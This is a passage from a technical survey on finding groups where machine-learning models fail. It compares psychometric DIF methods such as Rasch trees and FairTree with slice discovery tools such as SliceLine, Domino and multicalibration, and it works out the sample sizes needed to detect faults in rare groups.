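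### Why a hidden class may not be a recognisable group

Evidence from outside the model supports that explanation. An earlier analysis by Bolt and colleagues used a second version of the test, in which some of the same questions came earlier, and reached similar conclusions. The answers alone could show that the last questions were harder for some people, but not that time was the reason.

A hidden class may not correspond to any real group. Wallin and Huang point out that if the items work identically in both classes, a two-class model makes the same predictions as a one-class model with an irregular distribution of ability. An extra class can therefore improve the fit just because ability isn't normally distributed. A class can also appear because some items are related for reasons the model leaves out. This is a serious problem for neural networks, whose features share calculations. Two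 features that depend on the same earlier step will often fail together. This could produce the 41 joint errors in the example above without any rare group.

Even a real class may not match the categories that people record. Wallin and Huang cite 2005 work by Cohen and Bolt in which the hidden groups corresponded only weakly to the recorded characteristic that a conventional DIF analysis would have used. They also warn against assigning each person to the most probable class and then treating the classes as known, because this discards the uncertainty about each person's class. The fitting procedure can produce different classes from different starting values, so analysts need to run it several times.

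A developer who fits such a model to features would still have to look at the inputs most likely to belong to the class and work out what they have in common. The radiologist who discovered the drain problem did much the same with the network's errors.

### Person-fit statistics

A *person-fit statistic* measures how improbable a person's pattern of answers is, given that person's ability. Suppose someone's chances of answering six questions correctly are 90%, 80%, 70%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The probability of getting the three easy questions right and the three hard ones wrong is 25%. The opposite pattern, which gives the same total score of 3, has a probability of about 1 in 28,000.

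One common statistic adds up the log probabilities of the person's six answers, subtracts the sum's expected value, and divides by its standard deviation. Here the expected value is −2.87 and the standard deviation is 1.34. The ordinary pattern has a sum of −1.37 and scores +1.1, while the reversed one has a sum of −10.23 and scores −5.5. A large negative score may mean that the person copied answers to the hard questions, was careless with the easy ones, or misunderstood the instructions.

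If we treat features as test items and inputs as the people taking the test, the statistic flags inputs on which the features conflict in an unusual way. For example, it might flag an X-ray of an untreated pneumothorax if the features that respond to the edge of the lung fire but those that respond to a chest drain do not. The statistic requires no group labels and can, in principle, flag a group with a single member.

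When a group is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 500 of 100,000 inputs belong to a rare group, and the statistic flags half of them and 1% of all other inputs. That makes 250 correct flags and 995 false ones, so only a fifth of the flagged inputs belong to the group. The cut-off is also hard to set. When ability is estimated from the same answers, the score has a smaller variance than the standard normal distribution, so the usual cut-offs flag too few people.

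Person-fit statistics also miss faults that all the features share. If every feature relied on the drain, none would activate on an untreated patient, which is the normal pattern for a healthy patient. Calculating the probabilities from the true label would reveal the failure, but the statistic would then mostly just identify the inputs that the model gets badly wrong.

### Trees that search recorded covariates

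Analysts often have recorded facts about people, called *covariates*, without knowing which of them matter. Strobl, Kopf and Zeileis (2013), in *Rasch Trees*, describe their method as a compromise between comparing groups chosen in advance and inferring hidden classes. It can find groups that nobody suspected, but it defines them by recorded covariates, so a person can understand them. A *Rasch tree* grows in four steps:

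1. Fit one Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty, to everyone.
2. For each covariate, test whether the item difficulties stay the same across its values.
3. If any covariate fails, split people on the one with the strongest evidence of change, at the value that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat the process within each part, and stop when no covariate fails or the parts become too small.

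*A New Method for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in the Rasch Model* (Strobl, Kopf and Zeileis, 2010) illustrates these steps with artificial data on 200 people and 20 questions. The tree first separates men from women, then men aged up to 34 from older men. Age showed no significant effect in the test of everyone together (p = 0.11), but a clear effect among men alone (p = 0.001). An analyst who compared people above and below the median age of 45 might have found nothing, because that split mixes affected and unaffected men.

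A Rasch tree shows which people differ, but it doesn't identify the faulty items. Comparing an item's difficulty between branches again requires an anchor. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) compared two sessions of a 13-question mathematics exam. Nearly all the other questions seemed to differ in difficulty between sessions when the first question was the anchor, but only three differed substantially when the anchor was a question that was identical in both sessions except for its numbers.

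*Item-focussed trees* address this by growing a separate tree for each item. For a given item and covariate, Tutz and Berger (2015), in *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning*, find the split with the largest difference in difficulty. Searching many splits will always turn up some difference by chance, so they repeat the search on many shuffled versions of the covariate to see how large a chance difference tends to be. An item that never splits counts as free of DIF.

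Tutz and Berger applied both kinds of tree to a general-knowledge quiz that 1,075 Bavarian students took on the website of the magazine *Der Spiegel*. The Rasch tree divided the students into four groups by gender and by how often they read the website. The item-focussed trees found DIF in 21 of the 45 questions and showed which students it affected in each. For example, a question asking students to recognise the head of Mercedes-Benz was hardest for women, and among men it was easier for frequent readers of the website.

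In simulations with 500 people, 20 items and four covariates, the item-focussed trees found at least 96% of the faulty items when DIF was strong, but only 43% to 53% when it was weak. They wrongly flagged about 3% of sound items. With two known groups, they found 81% of the items with weak DIF, compared with 84% for Mantel-Haenszel, so searching for groups reduced detection only slightly in that case. *Detection of Uniform and Non-Uniform Differential Item Functioning by Item Focussed Trees* (2015) extends the method to nonuniform DIF.

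Small branches can produce extreme estimates. In an intelligence test that 273 students took, one item asked what a watch always needs. No student over 29 answered it correctly, so the tree split at that age. Without the small penalty that Tutz and Berger added, the estimated difficulty for the older students would have been infinite. Such a result may reflect a real difference or just a handful of wrong answers.

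### FairTree

Rasch trees look for covariates along which the difficulty of test items changes. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts them to machine learning by looking for changes in a model's errors instead.

For each input, the *residual* R is the model's prediction minus the true value. To test a covariate such as age, FairTree sorts the inputs from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of the residuals, after subtracting their overall average R̄ from each:

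W(i) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rᵢ − i × R̄) / (σ × √n)

Here i is the number of inputs added so far, n is the total number, and σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. W, called a *cumulative-sum process*, starts and ends at zero. If the errors are unrelated to age, it fluctuates randomly in between. If the model's predictions are too high for young people, W climbs as young people are added and falls back afterwards. The test statistic is W's largest distance from zero. In large samples without bias, it exceeds 1.358 about 5% of the time, so FairTree uses that value as the 5% cut-off.

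Suppose there are 500 inputs, residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 at any given age, and predictions for the 50 youngest people are too high by 0.25 on average. The overall average residual is 0.025, so the running total rises by 50 × 0.225 = 11.25 over those people. Dividing by σ × √n, which is 11.3, gives a peak of about 1.0. This is below the cut-off, so, chance variation aside, the test would miss the fault. If the predictions were too high by the same amount for the 100 youngest people, the peak would be about 1.75, well above the cut-off.

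Categories such as occupations have no natural order, so FairTree uses half of the data to rank them by average residual and tests that order on the other half. This split leaves fewer members of a rare category for the test.

A model's errors can also be larger in one group without being consistently too high or too low. FairTree therefore runs a second cumulative sum test on the squared residuals. If the test for bias has found a break, FairTree first subtracts the average residual on each side of the break, so that bias doesn't look like extra variance. Each test uses a 2.5% significance level. Debelak suggests that developers may need to change how they train the model if they find bias, while high variance often means the group needs more or better data.

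The variance test is useful for the earlier example of a feature that reverses in a rare group. That feature missed 19 of 20 rare positives, each with a residual of −1, and gave false alarms on 19 of 20 rare negatives, each with a residual of +1. These residuals average to zero, so the bias test has nothing to detect. But the average squared residual is 0.95 for rare inputs and 0.05 for common ones, and the variance test is designed to detect this kind of difference.

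FairTree tests every covariate in this way and corrects for the number of tests. It splits the data on the covariate with the smallest p-value, at the point where the sum is furthest from zero, and then repeats the process in each part. Repeated splitting can find a fault that affects only boys who write on one topic, for instance. FairTree stops when no test is significant or a part would have fewer than ten inputs. Debelak also tried a version that replaces the cumulative sum with a *permutation test*, which shuffles group membership 5,000 times to see how large a difference chance can produce.

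### FairTree compared with SliceLine

Debelak simulated an essay-scoring program and compared both versions of FairTree with SliceLine, a machine-learning tool that searches combinations of categories for subsets with high error. SliceLine has a threshold that controls how much weight it gives to a subset's higher error. Debelak ran it at 0.60, the default according to the paper, and at 0.90, to make it more sensitive. The table shows how often each method detected a difference of 0.25 between two groups in a sample of 500.

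| Smaller group | FairTree, cumulative sum | FairTree, permutation | SliceLine at 0.60 | SliceLine at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 inputs (10%) | 31.5% | 19.2% | 0% | 5.2% |
| 100 inputs (20%) | 90.8% | 28.2% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 250 inputs (50%) | 99.9% | 34.2% | 0% | 36.2% |

The drop from 90.8% to 31.5% is partly due to the choice of statistic. The expected peak is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the group's share of the data, so a small group produces a low peak even when its average is clearly different. In the worked example, directly comparing the 50 youngest people with the other 450 gives a difference of about 3.3 standard errors, above the usual cut-off of 1.96, so someone who already suspected the group would probably find the fault. For numeric covariates, Rasch trees use a statistic that corrects for the group's share but has a higher cut-off. Debelak leaves other statistics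 for FairTree to future work.

At 0.60, SliceLine detected nothing in any of the simulations that measured power. At 0.90, it found a difference where none existed in 94% of samples of 100, 76% of samples of 200, 26% of samples of 500 and 3% of samples of 1,000. The cumulative-sum version of FairTree gave false alarms in 2% to 5% of samples at every size.

These results come from FairTree's author, and the comparison favours a method built as a significance test. SliceLine ranks subsets by a score, and a fixed threshold on that score doesn't guarantee a 5% false alarm rate. Debelak argues that the best threshold depends on the sample size and on the unknown size of the effect. However, an analyst could shuffle the errors among the inputs, run SliceLine on the shuffled data, and choose the threshold that gives false alarms 5% of the time. This wouldn't require knowing the size of the effect,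 and would allow a fairer comparison of power.

Debelak also simulated several more complicated situations. When a minority of 10% had a larger bias of 0.5, the cumulative-sum version identified the right covariate in 93% of samples of 500, compared with 5% for SliceLine at 0.90. In every sample, FairTree also found the fault that affected only boys writing on one topic. It could usually distinguish the kinds of fault, correctly classifying 89% of pure bias and 83% of pure variance differences.

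FairTree did worse when two covariates were correlated, and it can identify the wrong one as the cause even when the right one has been recorded. In one simulation, the program scored essays on a certain topic too low, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The cumulative-sum version detected a problem in every sample but correctly identified topic as the cause in only 66% of them. The pneumothorax classifiers that seemed to perform differently for men and women had a similar confounder, because drains were more common in one sex.

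Debelak's example with real data uses the Adult Census data set, which covers some 48,000 Americans. A random forest predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, with an accuracy of 85.5%. Debelak then altered its predictions on the test data, adding 0.35 for everyone under 25 and random noise for everyone who worked more than 55 hours a week. Both versions of FairTree flagged age and working hours, as well as a difference by education that Debelak had not introduced. Neither flagged a shuffled copy of age included as a control.

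The permutation version correctly classified the age fault as bias and the hours fault as variance. The cumulative-sum version classified both as a mixture, probably because small natural differences were significant in a test set of about 9,000 people. It took 22 milliseconds, compared with 26 seconds for the permutation version.

When Debelak grouped ages and hours into bands of ten, FairTree placed the break at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine, run on the same bands at 0.90, missed both faults and reported men as the problem group. The example shows the harm of dividing a numeric covariate at the wrong places. It provides less evidence about the repeated splitting, because Debelak ranked the covariates by their overall p-values instead of running the full recursion.

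### What FairTree leaves out

FairTree tests a model's errors, not its individual features. If a model compensates for a faulty feature with others, its errors may look the same in every group, and FairTree will find nothing. If FairTree does find a difference, it doesn't show which feature is responsible. An analyst could replace the model's prediction with a single feature's value if the feature and the label use the same scale, but Debelak didn't test this.

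FairTree also doesn't match inputs on the construct. The model in an earlier example detects 90% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives in every group, so it has no DIF. In a group with 90% positives, its average residual is −0.06, because most errors are misses. In a group with 10% positives, it is +0.26, because most errors are false alarms. With enough data, FairTree would report a bias. Running FairTree separately on positives and negatives would solve this for a yes-or-no label. On positives alone, a difference in average residual is a difference in detection rate, as in a DIF test matched on the true label.

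Most importantly, FairTree can split only on recorded covariates. It could find the drain problem if the hospital's data had a column for drains. If the data had only age, sex and X-ray machine type, FairTree might find a weaker difference in a covariate that correlates with drains, or no difference at all. Images and text often come without such columns, so somebody has to create them or search the model's representation of the inputs for groups.

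## Slice discovery methods in machine learning

A slice discovery method takes a trained model and a set of labelled inputs, and finds groups of inputs on which the model does badly. It automates the search that the radiologist did by eye when he noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The inputs should be new to the model, because large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and so make few errors on it that an analyst could study.

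Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the problem as finding a slice S for which

average loss in S > average loss overall + ε

Here the loss measures how wrong the model is on an input, and ε is a margin the analyst chooses. The slice should also be as coherent as possible, so a person can tell what its members share. Without that requirement, the problem would be trivial, because the set of all misclassified inputs has an error rate of 100%.

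Slice discovery methods differ mainly in how they define coherence. In a table, a slice is coherent if a few column values define it. Images and text have no columns, so methods for these data look for inputs with similar representations in a neural network.

### Searching combinations of attributes

A slice of a table might be "country = Germany and sex = male". The number of possible slices grows quickly with the number of conditions. A table with 20 columns of five values each has 100 slices with one condition, 4,750 with two and 142,500 with three.

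SliceFinder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe, starts with the simplest slices. It compares the losses inside a slice with those outside it by their *effect size*:

φ = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 1 means that the two sets of losses differ by about one standard deviation. SliceFinder also runs Welch's t-test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference and doesn't assume equal variances. The search has three steps:

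1. Test every slice that has one condition.
2. Report those that are statistically significant and have an effect size above a threshold, such as 0.4.
3. Add a condition to each slice that failed, skip any that fall inside a slice already reported, and repeat until there are enough slices.

For a model that used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the slices SliceFinder reported included married people (14,065 of about 30,000 people, effect size 0.58) and 94 people with the same recorded capital gain (effect size 0.87).

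Testing many slices produces false alarms. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Suppose a model is wrong on eight of the ten members of a rare group and on 3% of the other 1,990 inputs. The effect size is about 2.4, which is very large, and the p-value is about 0.00014. If the search covers only the 100 simplest slices, the corrected p-value is 0.014, which is still significant. If it also covers the 4,750 pairs, the corrected p-value rises to about 0.7, which is not significant.

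SliceFinder uses *alpha-investing* instead, which doesn't require the number of tests in advance. It starts with a budget of false-alarm probability, uses some on each test, and adds to the budget after each significant result. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. SliceFinder uses the budget aggressively on early tests, which cover the largest slices within each level, so the method suits large groups better than rare ones. SliceFinder also combines a column's less common values into a single "other" category, which can hide a rare group before testing begins.

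A gap in accuracy between a slice and the other inputs can come from different shares of positives, so it does not always imply a violation of equalized odds, although Chung and colleagues argue that it does. It is safer to search positives and negatives separately, as with FairTree.

### Exact and exhaustive searches

SliceLine, by Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, finds the slices with the highest scores exactly. The score rewards a high error rate and penalises a small slice:

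score = w × (error in slice / overall error − 1) − (1 − w) × (n / slice size − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The whole data set scores zero, and SliceLine looks for slices that score higher.

Adding a condition to a slice can't increase its size or its total error. SliceLine uses this to calculate an upper limit on the score of any narrower slice, and skips those that can't be among the highest-scoring. It also tests many slices at once by matrix multiplication. Each input is a row of zeros and ones recording its attribute values, and each slice is a similar row recording its conditions. The dot product of the two rows is the number of conditions the input meets, so the input belongs to a three-condition slice if the result is 3. The version in Apache SystemDS, an open-source machine-learning system, needs only a table of attributes and a list of errors.

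The scores SliceLine gives rare groups depend heavily on the weight. If a model is wrong on 80% of a group that makes up 0.5% of the data and on 3% of everything else, the group scores about +11.5 at a weight of 0.95 and −66 at 0.60. At 0.60, even a slice with a tenth of the data needs more than seven times the average error to score above zero. This helps explain why SliceLine found nothing at that setting in Debelak's simulations.

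Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) present DivExplorer, a tool that examines every slice above a minimum size, in *Looking for Trouble*. In a second 2021 paper, *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, they criticise SliceFinder for not searching the subgroups of the slices it reports. A group's error rate is a poor guide to the error rates of its subgroups, so a moderately bad slice may contain a much worse one.

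DivExplorer calculates a slice's *divergence*, the difference between a statistic in the slice and the same statistic in the whole data set. Pastor and colleagues used it on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants and their risk scores for reoffending. The false-alarm rate was 9% overall but 68% for men under 25 with more than three prior offences, a divergence of 0.59.

DivExplorer divides the divergence among the three conditions using *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. It adds the conditions one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the divergence. The divergence for people of either sex under 25 with more than three prior offences was 0.53, so adding "male" last contributes about 0.07. Averaged over all orders, sex contributed little, while age and prior offences contributed more, in similar amounts.

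A search for divergent false-alarm rates is close to a DIF test, because it compares only people with the same true label, those who did not reoffend. The main difference is that the analyst doesn't choose the groups. The third group on the COMPAS list had a t-value of 3.8, which would be strong evidence in a single planned comparison but is weaker when the group is among the most extreme of many. The minimum group size in that analysis was 1.75% of the data, about 100 people, so DivExplorer would have missed any smaller group, however high its error rate.

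### Domino

For images, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses networks such as CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures. These networks turn both images and text into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs in which birds usually appear against the sky, and now reports birds in pictures of empty sky. Domino would look for this slice of empty-sky pictures in three steps.

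Domino converts every image into an embedding. Pictures of the sky end up near one another, even though no column in the data records "sky".

**Slicing.** Domino then fits a mixture model in which the hidden classes are slices. Within a slice, the embeddings follow a normal distribution, and the labels and predictions each have fixed probabilities. The model maximises

Σ log Σ P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

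where the outer sum covers the images and the inner sum covers the slices. With γ at zero, this is ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ puts more weight on the label and the prediction, which separates the empty skies that the classifier got wrong from those it got right.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings in it and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest, which here should be something like "sky".

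Unlike the mixture models from psychometrics, this one has no ability variable, and its slices depend on appearance as well as on errors.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity to build 1,235 problems in which the weak slice was known. In some, the slice was a rare subclass that made up between 1% and 10% of its class. In others, the label was correlated with another attribute, or the slice had unusually many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first among the candidate phrases for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of slices with wrong labels.

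These 2022 results were a clear improvement, but they are least encouraging for correlation slices, the kind that shortcuts produce. On correlation slices in natural images, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that just sorts images by true label and prediction. A likely reason is that when a shortcut causes most errors, the missed positives already form a fairly coherent group, which further clustering may split.

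### Do the slices help people understand failures?

A slice is useful only if it lets someone work out where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and ran two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on five kinds of object, including trains and broccoli. As a baseline, they drew random samples of the network's errors.

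Each student saw 12 slices, with up to 20 images from each, and wrote down a group on which they thought the network did badly. The students didn't know which method had produced a slice. The researchers then collected other images that matched each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of that kind of object in general.

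Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to test. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the slices that Domino and PlaneSpot produced.

Slices that looked coherent were no more reliable than slices overall. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the methods look for errors, so a slice may contain an unrepresentative sample of the group it seems to show.

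For example, suppose a network misses 30% of all trains, including 60 of the 200 photographed in snow. A method that looks for similar errors might return 20 of those 60. A viewer who sees only these 20 images concludes that snow is the problem, although the network's miss rate in snow is also 30%.

To check the hypothesis, an analyst has to find both the snowy trains that the network recognised and those it missed. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for this kind of check on text. SemSlicer takes a criterion such as "related to Muslims", writes a prompt for it, and has a language model label every text in the data set. It can include a comment that mentions Saudi Arabia but not Islam, which a keyword search would miss. The analyst can then use the labels to run an ordinary DIF test, preferably on data that wasn't used to find the slice.

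### Newer methods

Yu and colleagues measure coherence directly. They link each image to the images with the most similar embeddings, and define a slice's *manifold compactness* as the average number of links from a member to other members. Their algorithm gives each image i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and maximises

Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × linkᵢⱼ

where linkᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The weights can't add up to more than a chosen share of the data, and the images with the highest weights form the slice.

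One study compared methods on a public set of 886 problems by *precision at 10*, the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. The study's own method averaged 47% for correlation slices, 61% for rare slices and 61% for slices with wrong labels, compared with 36%, 53% and 52% for Domino. Applied to a hair-colour classifier, it found a slice of blond people on which accuracy was 34%, compared with 76% for all blond people. Every face in a random sample from the slice was male. However, the analyst has to choose the slice's size. If they choose 5% of the data and the faulty group makes up 0.5%, at least nine-tenths of the slice will come from outside the group.

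*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from explanations instead of clusters. A language model uses general knowledge and descriptions of the images to propose causes of failure in object detection, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Another model, which handles images and text, scores how well each object fits each explanation. GH-ESD keeps an explanation if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

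GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73 on a new collection of expert-labelled failures, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which combines simple tags. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, of which 74% matched a known failure, and these covered 90% of the known failures. HiBug2 proposed 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and these covered 71% of the known failures. Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. Its precision was 0.62 without the explanations drawn from the data and 0.21 with only those explanations. An unusual failure that no language model would suggest may therefore be harder to find. Zhang and colleagues also warn that statistical analysis may not reveal failures that are underrepresented in the data.

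In *active slice discovery*, a person helps with the search. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, start with a few examples from a slice and train a small classifier to find others. They then have a person repeatedly label the examples on which the classifier is least certain. They tested this on online comments, using internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1. For comments that readers marked with "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

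On several slices, 2% to 10% of the labels were enough for competitive accuracy. Slices with obvious vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier than those defined by readers' reactions. But accuracy is a poor measure for a very rare slice. If the slice makes up 0.5% of the data, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 99.5% of the time. The person also needs some examples of the slice to start.

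### Linking errors to concepts

*CB-SLICE*, by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), comes closest to identifying the feature at fault. It works on *concept bottleneck models*, which predict concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then predict the label from those concepts. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the model's wrong predictions, groups the errors by the model's predicted values for those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most determine which errors belong to it.

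Waterbirds is a set of pictures in which landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. In one test on it, CB-SLICE had a precision at 10 of 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino on the same model. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. One likely reason Domino's scores differ is that Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, where few birds appear on the "wrong" background.

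CB-SLICE also found a group of landbirds that the model misclassified because it wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of the birds in the data with that concept are waterbirds. The method works only on models of this type and needs labels for the concepts, 112 of them for the birds' parts alone. It can't identify a concept as the cause if nobody has listed it.

### Multicalibration

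Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for faulty scores across a very large collection of groups. The collection might contain every group that a small decision tree can define. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group g in the collection and every score v,

|average of (label − score) among members of g with score v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. For example, if 200 members of a group have a score of 0.8, about 160 of them should be positive.

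There are too many groups to check individually, so an auditor trains another model to predict the difference between label and score from the inputs. If its predictions are also accurate on new data, the inputs with the largest predicted differences form a group with faulty scores. The developer corrects those scores and repeats the audit until it finds no more such groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared Domino with other methods, including one based on *multiaccuracy*, a weaker version that doesn't separate inputs by score.

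Many versions of the guarantee can also miss rare groups because they multiply a group's average difference by its share of the data. If a group makes up 0.5% of the data, has scores of 0.8 and is 40% positive, the result is 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.01, the audit would not flag this group or any other that makes up less than 1% of the data.

Multicalibration is also a form of prediction invariance, not measurement invariance. Suppose 10% of the patients in a group are ill, but a model can't tell which ones and gives everyone in the group a score of 0.1. The scores are perfectly calibrated for the group, but a doctor who investigates only scores above 0.5 would miss every ill patient in it. A DIF test matched on the true label would reveal the difference in detection rates. A multicalibration audit would reveal it only if its collection of groups included one that separated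 the ill patients from the healthy ones.

### Comparison with DIF tests

Unlike an ordinary DIF test, slice discovery requires no anchors or model of a construct, and it can identify candidate groups that nobody had thought of.

Slice discovery doesn't usually distinguish a faulty model from a difficult group. Yu and colleagues searched for failures in a pedestrian detector and found a slice of pictures taken at night. The detector's average precision, a common measure of detection quality, was 54% on that slice and 71% overall. Pedestrians are harder to see at night, so the detector might work equally well by day and by night on pedestrians who are equally visible. In that case, psychometricians would call the gap in precision "impact". To test for differential item functioning (DIF), an analyst would have to match the pictures on visibility.

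Like FairTree, slice discovery misses a faulty feature if other features compensate for it. Suppose a model takes a majority vote of five features, each right on 95% of common inputs, with independent errors. In a rare group, one feature is right on only 5% of inputs, while the other four work as before. The model's accuracy falls from 99.9% on common inputs to 98.7% in the rare group. This drop is far smaller than the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues required when they built their test problems. A DIF test of the faulty feature would compare its 95% accuracy on common inputs with its 5% accuracy in the rare group.

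The hidden fault could still cause errors if the other features stopped working in a new setting or a developer removed them. Waterbirds contains a milder case. The background is misleading for every landbird on water, but Konforti and colleagues' model still classified about 80% of these birds correctly. A method that analyzes only errors includes only the other 20%, and may attribute their misclassification to something else those birds have in common, such as their size.

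As with FairTree, an analyst could replace the model's prediction with a single feature's output, if the feature is meant to indicate the label. Each feature needs its own search, which is practical for a table with 20 columns but takes a lot of compute for a sparse autoencoder with 65,000 latents. Each extra search also increases the number of false alarms.

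## How rare a group can be before the tests miss it

If a group makes up 1 input in 1,000, a labelled test set of 10,000 holds about ten of its members. Every method described so far, from Mantel-Haenszel to slice discovery, can use only those ten to measure accuracy in the group. If a feature is right on six of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy in the group runs from 31% to 83%. (The Wilson interval suits small samples better than the usual textbook formula.) The feature could be worse than guessing in this group, or only moderately weaker than elsewhere.

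Those four errors are strong evidence of a fault if the developer chose the group in advance, because a feature that is 95% accurate makes four or more errors on ten inputs only about once in a thousand tries. They are weaker evidence if the developer found the group by searching through many. In a search of 1,000 groups of ten inputs each, about one group will have four or more errors by chance, even if the feature is 95% accurate on all of them.

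### How many members a test needs

A test's *power* is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁, a group needs roughly this many members:

n = ((z₁ × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Here z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate (1.96 for 5%) and z₂ on the power (0.84 for 80%). If accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, the fraction is (0.427 + 0.364) / 0.2 = 3.96, and its square is 15.7, so the test needs 16 members of the group. The formula treats the 95% as known, which is reasonable when thousands of common inputs are available.

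With 1,000 candidate groups, the Bonferroni correction lowers the false-alarm rate for each test to 0.005%. This raises z₁ to 4.06 and n to 39. If 1 in 1,000 inputs belongs to a group, the developer would need about 16,000 labelled inputs to test one named group and 39,000 to test 1,000 candidates.

The formula assumes that the number of errors follows a normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives the exact probabilities. For 16 members, the formula gives a cut-off of three errors. A sound group has at least three errors 4.3% of the time, and a group with 75% accuracy does 80% of the time, so the exact calculation supports the figure of 16.

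The figure of 39 is too low. For a group of that size, the formula puts the cut-off at eight errors, which a sound group reaches with a probability of 0.06%, twelve times the intended rate. Across 1,000 independent sound groups, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 45% instead of 5%. The normal curve fits poorly because a sound group of 39 has only two errors on average, and the true distribution has a much longer tail on the high side. Restoring the intended rate requires a cut-off of ten errors, which reduces the power to 52%. The group needs 58 members to bring the power back to 80%.

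| Candidate groups | Members needed, by the formula | Members needed, exactly | Labelled inputs at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 24 | 31 | 31,000 |
| 100 | 32 | 44 | 44,000 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 58 | 58,000 |

The last column gives averages. A random sample of 16,000 inputs contains fewer than 16 members of the group 47% of the time, and a developer who wants to be 90% sure of having 16 needs about 21,000 inputs. If the fault affects only detection, only positive members count, so the developer needs twice as many inputs when half of the members are positive.

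With only the ten members of the rare group in the original test set, the test's power is 47% when it checks one named group and 2% when it checks 1,000 candidate groups. Developers face the same shortage of examples when they choose between trained models by their accuracy on a rare group.

The size of the fault matters even more than the number of candidate groups. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 50% in one named group takes five members, but detecting a fall to 85% takes 52. Less efficient statistics need more members. FairTree, for example, missed a moderate bias in a group of 50 more than two-thirds of the time.

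### Minimum group sizes in test practice

Psychometricians usually want far more than 16 people. The ETS report *DIF Detection With Small Samples* (Yu, Moses and colleagues, 2008) describes samples of fewer than 200 as a challenge for DIF analysis.

Test developers need large groups because they look for small faults. Cichrová and colleagues translate the ETS cut-offs into success rates. If half of the reference group answers an item correctly at some level of ability, a delta of −1 means that about 39% of equally able focal-group members do, and a delta of −1.5 means about 35%. By the formula above, when the reference group is very large, detecting a delta of −1 takes about 175 focal-group members and detecting a delta of −1.5 takes about 80. Both numbers roughly double when the groups are the same size. A minimum near 200 therefore reflects the size of the differences that matter in a school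 test. A feature that misses most of a rare group has a much larger fault, so a few dozen inputs can reveal it.

The size of the smaller group is the main constraint. *Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram*, a planning chart for Rasch analyses, relies on a t-statistic:

t = D / (S × √(1/F + 1/R))

where D is the difference in item difficulty in log-odds, F and R are the sizes of the focal and reference groups, and S is a standard deviation that the chart sets at 1.88. With 16 focal-group members, D has to be about 0.92 to reach significance, however large the reference group is. Even then, a true difference of exactly that size would go undetected about half the time.

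Few studies of DIF test group sizes close to as unequal as those a rare group produces. In *Differential item functioning analysis in large scale assessments*, Calderón, Rodríguez and Cervantes examined Mantel-Haenszel for a Colombian school examination, with group size ratios of up to 1:25. By comparison, a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs has a ratio of 1:999.

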